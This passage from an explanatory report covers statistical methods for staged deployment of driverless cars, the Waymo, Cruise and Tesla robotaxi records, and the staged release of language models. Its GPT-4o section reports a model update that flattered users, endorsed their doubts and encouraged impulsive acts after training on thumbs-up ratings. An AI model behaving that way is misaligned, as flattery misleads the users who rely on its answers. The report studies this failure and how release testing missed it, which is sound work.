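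With *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the minimum comes at *x* ≈ 0.69. A faulty system would then have had a 69% chance of a clean record so far, but only about a 16% chance (0.69⁵) of getting through five times as much again. The formula gives

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69⁶) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) ≈ 0.911 / 0.969 ≈ 0.94.

An assessor who is 90% confident that a system has no faults can be at least 90% confident, before the first trip, that the first 5,000 trips will be free of mishaps, because a fault-free system will have none. After 1,000 trips without a mishap, the assessor can be at least 94% confident about the next 5,000, a gain of four percentage points.

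In this example, the probability that the system is fault-free rises from 90% to about 93% (0.9 / 0.969). Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using 93% as the new *P* for the next stage, because the worst case depends on the question. If the question is whether the system has a fault, the worst case is a fault so mild that a clean record is almost no evidence against it, which leaves *P* at 90%. The assessor should keep the original *P* and let *T* grow.

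### The confidence horizon

Bishop and colleagues call *kT* the confidence horizon: the amount of future operation for which the required confidence still holds. These rows from their table give the *P* that an assessor needs for horizons of different lengths:

| Horizon, as a multiple of past operation (*k*) | *P* for 90% confidence | *P* for 95% confidence | *P* for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
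| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An assessor who starts out 50% sure that the system is fault-free can reach 95% confidence that it will extend its record of safe operation by a fifth. To be as confident that it will extend the record a hundredfold, the assessor has to start out about 95% sure that it is fault-free, so the record adds almost nothing.

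If the fleet stays the same size, the horizon in calendar time is also *k* times the time elapsed. With *k* = 5, one year without a mishap supports another five. A growing fleet uses up the same amount of operation sooner. Suppose a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate. After twice as long, the average fleet has been twice as large and has run for twice as long, so the total operation grows with the square of the time. To reach *k* + 1 times today's total, the time since production began has to grow by a factor of √(*k* + 1). The calendar horizon is therefore

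√(*k* + 1) − 1

times the time elapsed. For *k* = 5, this is about 1.45. A factory that adds 120 vehicles a year, for example, will have accumulated 60 vehicle-years after the first year. The horizon is 300 more, and the fleet will reach the total of 360 after about 2.45 years. The production rate makes no difference to this ratio as long as it stays constant.

A sudden jump in production shortens the horizon. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run on a restricted site, such as a mine, for 24 months without a mishap. They accumulate 120 vehicle-months, and with *k* = 5 the horizon is another 600, or ten years for the same five vehicles. If the manufacturer then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet will reach 600 more vehicle-months in about 10 months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon from falling below about 15 months. The manufacturer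 can use this calculation to choose a growth rate that leaves it time to react.

### A growing test fleet

Bishop and colleagues also give an example of driverless cars on public roads. The assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres. This isn't quite the same as having no fault, but each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, so this rate would add at most about a 1% chance of an accident over 100 vehicle-months. Bishop and colleagues ignore that risk during this early period. They require a 90% chance of no mishap, which gives *k* = 3, so the fleet grows from one car to three and then nine.

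The last column of the table below adds an invented fault that causes a mishap every ten vehicle-months on average. The starting assumption is a 20% chance that the cars have this fault.

| Stage | Vehicle-months so far | Horizon | Vehicle-months driven | Chance that the first mishap occurs here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1, one car | 0 | None | 1 | 1.9% |
| Month 2, three cars | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.7% |
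| Month 3, nine cars | 4 | 12 | 9 | 8.0% |
| Next 4.3 months, nine cars | 13 | 39 | 39 | 5.3% |

The paper gives the second month a "probability of mishap at most 90%", which must be a slip for 10%, since the required chance of *no* mishap is 90%.

In the first month there is no past operation, so the formula gives only *P*, and the chance of a mishap could be as high as 20%, twice what the assessor accepts later. Putting the first car on the road therefore needs a justification other than a clean record.

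The later allowances also accumulate. Three stages that each have a 10% chance of a mishap have a combined chance of 27% (1 − 0.9³), and ten have a combined chance of 65%. A regulator that approves one stage at a time could accept a total risk that it would have refused at the start. In this model, though, the total can't exceed 1 − *P*, or 20% here, because a fault-free system never causes a mishap. In the table, the total is 19.9%, although no single stage has a chance above 10%.

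This cap is only as reliable as the assessor's *P*. It also fails for a large fleet if the cars have even the low accident rate left out of the example. A car that averages one accident per 100 million kilometres has only a 37% chance of driving that far without one.

The cap also doesn't limit how dangerous the system could be if it does have a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine an assessor who is 90% sure that a piece of aircraft software has no catastrophic fault. If such a fault could mean a 1% chance of disaster on every flight, they think people would probably refuse to accept the software. The developer would also need evidence that the software would rarely fail even if it did have a fault.

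### Koopman's objection

In the abstract of a lecture, *SCSC Talk* (2022), Carnegie Mellon safety engineer Philip Koopman rejects bootstrapping from test exposure, which means using a clean record to justify further testing. He argues that this puts other road users at undue risk. He makes the same objection to "probably perfect" arguments, which start from a probability that the system has no fault, and to phased releases of software updates. He proposes that developers instead bootstrap on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

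The thirteen vehicle-months driven by the test fleet above amount to only 130,000 kilometres. A car that killed someone every 10 million kilometres on average would be about 15 times as deadly as human drivers in the United States, but it would still have a 98.7% chance of covering that distance without a death. The fleet's clean record is therefore almost no evidence that its cars are less dangerous than that, and confidence that they won't kill anyone has to come from other evidence.

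In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept that the problem is circular, because only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, and that uncertainty is a reason not to allow large-scale use. Even a small pilot requires first deciding that the car is safe enough for one. They propose doing as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practical, following established engineering standards, and continuing to gather evidence after deployment in a company whose culture takes safety seriously.

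A hypothetical developer could run 10 billion miles of simulation based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, add 10 million miles of road tests, and still miss rare dangers. If there are 50 kinds of dangerous event, each of which happens once in 100 million miles on average, the recorded driving will probably miss about 18 of them. A deployed fleet will then meet one of those 18 about every 5.4 million miles. Together, they are too common to support a claim of one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

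Koopman and Wagner want developers to track safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If the safety case claims that the car keeps a safe distance from cyclists, every breach counts against the claim, even if nobody is hurt. If a fault causes 99 near misses for each crash, there is a 99% chance that the first sign of it will be a near miss. Tracking these indicators works only if the developer investigates near misses and corrects their causes, and it doesn't help with a fault that causes a crash without warning.

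Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has taken a similar approach, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). It predicted its total risk from simulations, closed-course tests and real driving, started with a small fleet and compared the results with the prediction. After 3 million miles, a vice president said the company had "quite a high confidence" in that prediction. At average US rates, human drivers would have about 2.3 injuries and 0.03 deaths over that distance, so the comparison is a much better test of predictions about minor crashes than of predictions about deaths. Zoox has published its method, so outsiders can now examine it, but no independent body has certified the result.

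### When the method fits

Bishop and colleagues concede much of this. They don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a complex driving system based on machine learning will never fail. They find such confidence more plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when lidar detects a fixed obstacle, on a vehicle that works in a mine or factory. The method may cover the whole working life of such vehicles, but they recommend it only for the early period of operation for cars sold to the public.

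A single mishap proves that the system isn't fault-free, so the confidence the method gives drops to zero. That is sensible after a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres, but not after one much later. A car that meets a target of one mishap per 100 million kilometres still has about a 10% chance of a mishap in the first 10 million and a 50% chance in the first 70 million. If it has one, the method can't distinguish it from a car that misses the target.

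The assessor can state a small failure probability instead of claiming perfection. But then, as in the earlier road-testing calculation, no amount of failure-free operation can support a probability lower than the one stated. To justify a lower one, the developer has to keep producing other evidence, such as more simulation or proofs of particular safety properties.

Evidence for *P* is also hard to find. It might come from similar products by the same team, or from the share of faults that the team's checks usually catch. But as Strigini and Povyakalo point out, nobody can be certain that the earlier products had no faults, because a fault may never have caused a failure. Bishop and colleagues give two examples of serious faults in expensive, heavily checked software. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the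 Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Koopman is right that a short clean record can't be the main reason to put a driverless car on the road. Bishop and colleagues' formula supports this, because in their examples most of the confidence comes from *P*, and at the first stage all of it does. But a developer can't decide from a safety case alone whether to add three cars or thirty. The safety case can provide the evidence for *P*, and the formula can then limit how fast the fleet grows. Bishop and colleagues see their work as part of the continuing assurance that Koopman advocates.

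Whether anyone can justify a *P* of 80% or 90% for a car in ordinary traffic is still disputed. With a *P* of about 50%, an assessor who wants a 90% chance of no mishap can extend the record by only half at each step, and the first step could have a 50% chance of a mishap. No responsible developer would accept that risk if the mishap were a death. The developer would have to improve the car or the evidence before driverless testing.

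### Changing the place or the software

Like the 3/*p* rule, the formula assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman objected in 2025 that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. A developer who updates weekly and discards the old record each time never has more than a week of driving experience with the current version. Bishop and colleagues suggest that if the developer can convincingly show that an update doesn't make the car less safe, it can count the old miles as if the new version had driven them.

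That condition is hard to meet when updates are frequent. If each weekly update has a 1% chance of introducing a dangerous fault, the chance that a year of updates introduces none is 0.99⁵² ≈ 59%. The original cap on total risk, 1 − *P*, applied only to the first version.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose giving partial credit to evidence gathered before conditions changed. In their example, a car keeps the same software and city but moves from winter to summer driving. For each season, the assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios (short sequences of traffic events). The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving, compared with 14% of winter driving. The assessor wants to show that the car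 fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported worst-case confidence is 84.4% with no winter evidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. The researchers find that more winter driving eventually adds little confidence, because the result depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, including the belief that summer is no worse than winter.

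These figures don't seem to be true worst cases under the conditions printed in the paper. Those conditions allow an assessor to put an 80% probability on a summer failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 and 20% on a rate just above one in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios, this assessor would be 82.7% confident, below the reported minimum of 84.4%. A similar calculation that includes the 1,000 winter scenarios gives 84.7% instead of the reported 89.9%. Old evidence may therefore add less confidence than the example suggests.

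Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. An update may be harder to handle than a change of season, because weather and traffic records can support the belief that summer is no worse, but the developer has to run new tests to support the same belief about an update.

### Missing details in the log

A developer also needs to know what kind of failure occurred. The safety monitor that Salako and Muhammad study can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log doesn't record which type each failure was, the omission makes no difference to the assessor's confidence until the first failure, but it can make an enormous difference after that.

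In their example, the assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions. After about 900 billion decisions without a failure, the assessor is 95% sure of an upper limit less than 1% higher than the original one. The monitor then fails once, and the assessor's confidence in that limit drops below 95%.

An assessor who ignores the type of failure would need about 10 billion more decisions without a failure to regain that confidence. An assessor who takes the type into account would need about 10 trillion, or 1,000 times as many. Even the larger figure assumes evidence that neither type of failure can be rarer than one in a million billion decisions. Without such evidence, no amount of failure-free operation is enough, because in the worst case a good monitor would never have this type of failure, and a single one proves that the monitor is bad.

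The less detailed log thus leads to higher confidence, which could reward a developer for keeping poor records. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every combination of failures that fits the log and using the lowest. For two failures of unknown type, the assessor would consider two unnecessary interventions, two missed dangers, and one of each.

Even a complete log with no failures can mislead if the decisions aren't independent. When Salako and Muhammad allow for some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rises at first as failure-free operation accumulates, then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may mean only that a self-driving car has stayed in easy conditions, such as dry roads in daylight.

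## Driverless taxis as a record of staged deployment

Driverless taxis have covered enough miles that the theory of staged deployment can be compared with practice. Three American companies have put them on public roads in stages: Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet; Cruise, which was owned by General Motors; and Tesla.

### Waymo's steps

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In April 2017 it started driving selected members of the public around the Phoenix suburbs, with a safety driver at the wheel. Later that year it tested cars there with nobody in the driver's seat. It began giving some of the selected riders driverless trips in 2019 and opened the driverless service to the public in October 2020. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) dates the later launches to 2022 in San Francisco,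 2023 in Los Angeles and 2024 in Austin. In San Francisco, Waymo's employees were again the first to ride without a driver.

In California, two agencies decide whether a driverless taxi company may expand. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning public use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers. Waymo received the state's first driverless testing permit in October 2018 and limited those cars to five communities around its headquarters (Hawkins, 2018). According to a California State Assembly analysis, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, six have received one to test without a driver, and three have received one for driverless deployment.

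Under rules the DMV approved in April 2026, a developer must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase before moving on, or 500,000 for heavy trucks (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By the 3/*p* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only rates above 60 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so the minimum can screen out only very bad systems, and the DMV must rely on its other criteria to judge the rest.

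Waymo's own evidence grew as its cars drove more miles. In February 2023, after a million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) reported two collisions of the kind people usually report to the police. A fleet no safer than human drivers would do that well about 23% of the time, so this was weak evidence. The company also pointed to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

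By the end of that year, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, had data from 7.1 million miles. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. In March 2024 the commission allowed Waymo to expand in Los Angeles and south of San Francisco, and to use freeways. Los Angeles's transport department had asked for hearings on disputed facts, but the commission found no important facts in dispute, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*.

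Waymo used this permission in stages. Employees tried freeway rides first, and the public couldn't take them until November 2025, about 20 months after the approval. Expansion can also be slow because two agencies are involved. The DMV approved a much larger area and a new vehicle on 21 November 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission accepted the passenger safety plan for them in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), dated 14 August 2026.

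### How the crash rates compare

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a paper from the IIHS, which US insurers fund. It has not yet passed peer review. The researchers started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads, which left 736. After reading each account, they judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of these crashes to the police.

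This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

Waymo publishes a comparison covering many more miles, using methods from peer-reviewed papers by its own employees. The latest of these papers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles.

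| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 81% | 82% |
| Reduction in crashes with serious injury or death | Not calculated | 95% |

The two reductions in injury crashes are almost identical, but they come from different crash rates. Waymo counts every alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues leave out crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the correction for unreported crashes, its reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

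Waymo's 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report in time, so the count may rise. Even if it doubled, the reduction would be about 90%.

Teoh and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. If crashes of empty cars had injured people as often as crashes of occupied ones, the number of crashes with a known or possible injury would have risen from 21 to about 29. If Waymo's injury rate rose by a similar proportion, it would still be roughly three-quarters below the human rate.

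The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. The result may not apply to every road user either. Based on three crashes, Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human one. The evidence is clearer in Waymo's larger dataset, which has 9 injury crashes involving cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

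Both comparisons leave out freeways and combine every version of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few miles for each one. The average is therefore weak evidence of whether the latest release has a fault.

The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers on city streets is strong, but the evidence about deaths is much weaker. Human drivers were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, so at that rate we would expect about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, but a fleet with the human rate would also have had none about a third of the time.

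At the human rate, 271 million miles would include about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's true rate were half that, we would expect about three, but a fleet with the human rate would also have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo considers its mileage too low to draw conclusions about deaths and doesn't report them separately. The 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths and a system that never changes.

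### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said that Cruise had first shown officials video that ended when the car stopped, and that the department received the rest on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the full video the day after the crash.

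Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators. Internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging, which the employees had not mentioned. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. But NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its written reports, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the next month.

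In one sense, staging contained the harm, because one person was hurt and Cruise had taken all its driverless cars off the road within four weeks. But the whole fleet had the fault, and Cruise recalled 950 cars. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 5 million miles has only a 5% to 39% chance of such a collision, so a system with this fault could easily pass an earlier stage. At Waymo's present scale, the same fault would probably have caused several injuries.

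The stage gate worked poorly. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. About a week later, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Teoh and colleagues count 38 driverless Cruise crashes in 2023 that were, or may have been, serious enough to report to the police, compared with 16 for Waymo, but they couldn't calculate a rate for Cruise because it hadn't published the necessary mileage. After the October collision, the DMV also depended on Cruise for the video it needed to decide whether to stop the service. To run a gate like this, regulators need evidence that the developer can't withhold, such as mandatory mileage reports and direct access to recordings.

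### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to intervene if necessary. The first riders were mostly influencers, along with a few selected customers. Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* reports that the company tested cars without these employees in December and gave its first rides without them in January 2026, using a small part of the fleet.

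Another car seemed to follow some of these taxis, but BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* notes that nobody had officially confirmed its purpose. A person in a following car may be able to report a problem or stop the taxi remotely, but can't reach the controls. Data collected by outside observers suggested that the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors by August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

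Tesla announced in September that its cars had driven more than a million miles without monitors, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In about five weeks, the fleet had added at least 1.6 times its earlier mileage. According to Bishop and colleagues' table, an assessor who wanted a 90% chance of no mishap over those added miles would have needed to start out at least 67% sure that the cars had no dangerous fault.

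Waymo had also driven a million miles by February 2023. Even a perfect record over that distance would be weak evidence about injuries and almost no evidence about deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, one day after its launch in Austin.

### Faults that appeared after expansion

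Waymo has had a series of recalls despite its low crash rate. For these cars, a recall usually means a software update, since Waymo owns the whole fleet.

A software release on 20 August 2025 introduced one fault. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking buses. When a car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and make it drive on, according to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Austin's school district reported 19 violations, including one while a student was still crossing the road. The release came at the start of the school year, so testing over the summer would have involved few school buses.

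Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). But *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026.

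Bad weather exposed another fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo slowed for a flooded road in San Antonio but then drove into the water. The same day, Waymo restricted where all 3,791 affected cars could drive in bad weather, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The restrictions seem not to have been enough, because Waymo had to pause service in Texas and Georgia in May when its cars kept entering flooded streets.

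The freeway problem took longer to appear. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports that Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within about six months of the public launch. The company took its cars off freeways in May 2026, recalled 3,871 of them in June and updated the software. The cars began returning to freeways on 29 July, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a reposted news story.

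In the autumn, three Waymos drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near San Francisco. Another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on a different freeway. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways in other states too.

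On 19 November Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes and had not yet finished the repair. It also filed a recall for intersections where a police officer directs traffic, after a collision in which the officer was briefly hidden from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had completed the update for these intersections on 6 November.

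| Fault | What exposed it | First response across the fleet | Did the problem return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | New software and a new school year | Update finished 89 days after the faulty release | Yes |
| Entering floodwater | Heavy rain | Driving restrictions the same day | Yes, within weeks |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | A new type of road | Freeway rides stopped in May 2026, software updated by late July | Yes, within four months |
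| Misreading police directions | A hidden officer | Update finished 6 November 2026 | Not known |

Minor crashes appeared early and were common enough for a few million miles to give a useful rate, which has stayed low as the fleet has grown. Some of the later faults also arose in common situations. Waymo's cars mishandled school buses and roadworks after a change in the software or the type of road. A larger fleet made such faults easier to notice, but millions of earlier miles could not have revealed a fault that a later release introduced. The freeway launch was a new stage and needed evidence that crash rates from city streets could not provide.

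Because Waymo controls every car, it can restrict the whole fleet within hours. A correct repair takes months, and at least two of its updates did not fix the problem they targeted. It makes sense to keep a restriction in place until the developer has tested the repair on the situation that caused the fault. Miles driven are a poor measure of this testing, since a car can cover thousands without meeting a closed lane. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that Waymo's cars enter a closed lane at most once in 1,000 encounters, it could require 2,995 encounters in a row without a mistake. Waymo could collect most of them in simulation and on freeways with a safety driver, who would stop the car before it reached the workers.

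## Staged release of large language models and agents

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can restrict it everywhere at once, as Waymo can with its cars, but gives up that control if it publishes the model's weights. Developers have released language models in stages since 2019. At first they limited the size of the models they released, and now they mostly limit who can use a model and for what.

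### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a user's text. It first published a version with 124 million parameters, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, the company wanted time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

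A canary release gives the finished system to a few people, whereas OpenAI gave weaker versions of its system to everybody. This made each stage a poor test of the next. If nobody used the small model to write spam, that may have been because it wrote too badly to be worth using.

Four research groups provided better evidence by studying the full model before its release. OpenAI had Cornell University examine whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute examine how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon look for bias, and the University of Texas study how easily software could detect its output.

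OpenAI published some of the results when it released the full model. Readers gave text from the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. A comparison with a fixed earlier version would have looked less reassuring, since the full model scored 0.84 higher than the 355-million-parameter version.

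Researchers at Middlebury showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. Suppose the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 1% of a million posts came from the model. It would flag 9,500 of the model's posts and 49,500 written by people.

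OpenAI found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had used it that way. In August it had said that misuse or a partner's findings could change its release plan, but it didn't specify what findings or how much misuse would do so. By November other developers had released larger models, so holding back the last version would have achieved little. OpenAI published that version partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

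### Releasing weights

A developer can't roll back a release of weights, because people who have downloaded them can keep using and sharing them. A leak can also end a staged release early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

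Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights and more than 3 million downloads a month. Users can switch off its filters or retrain it to remove its safety training, and OpenAI has no central record of what they do. Casper and colleagues recommend offering limited access first, while the developer can still change the safeguards or cancel the release. One experimental option is to run part of the model on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. This is slower, and nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the part kept on the server.

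### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

The model generally did well in offline tests of its behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. A small share of users tried the new version in a trial and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the user trial over the testers' impressions.

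A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Part of the new training rewarded answers that got a thumbs-up from users, and the trial also counted thumbs-up ratings, so a model that flatters people can do well on both. The trial needed a different test oracle, such as reviewers who checked whether the model agreed with users when it shouldn't.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got it back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

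OpenAI rolled the update back quickly, but all ChatGPT users had the faulty version for about two days before the first correction, and OpenAI couldn't take back the advice the model had given them. Keeping the update at 5% or 20% of users for a few more days would have reduced the number of people affected. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy, said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when the user trial looks good, and planned an extra phase for volunteers before some launches.

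### The stages used now

Developers of the most capable models now use roughly the following stages, though they sometimes overlap or change the order.

| Stage | What it limits | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Who can use the model and which systems it can reach | Astra had to pass an alignment check before employees used it |
| Outside testers | Who can use it and for what purpose | The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before release |
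| Vetted users | Which organisations get the dangerous abilities | Partners with access to Claude Mythos Preview |
| General access with filters | What the model will help with | Claude Fable 5, and Astra for paying ChatGPT users |
| Wider permissions | How many users get fewer restrictions | Verification programmes for security teams |

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of a large increase in its capabilities. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's claim that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

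The partners got a model with few restrictions. *Project Glasswing*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's documents, says that automated classifiers monitored for misuse but didn't block any of the partners' requests. The safety of this stage therefore depended on whom Anthropic chose. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company started with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more organisations.

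On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted launch, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that this model, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, while existing partners got Mythos 5 with some of them lifted. Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the latest public model, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use.

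OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra followed a similar pattern. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its risk rules. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and began the release two days later.

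OpenAI limited the first stage of Astra's release to organisations in a security programme called Daybreak, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The limit on Astra's hacking abilities lasted longer. Fortune (2026) reports that only a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, could use them in full. OpenAI would widen access once it was confident that the model helped defenders without too much potential for misuse. This criterion is sensible, but the announcement included no numerical threshold that outsiders could check.

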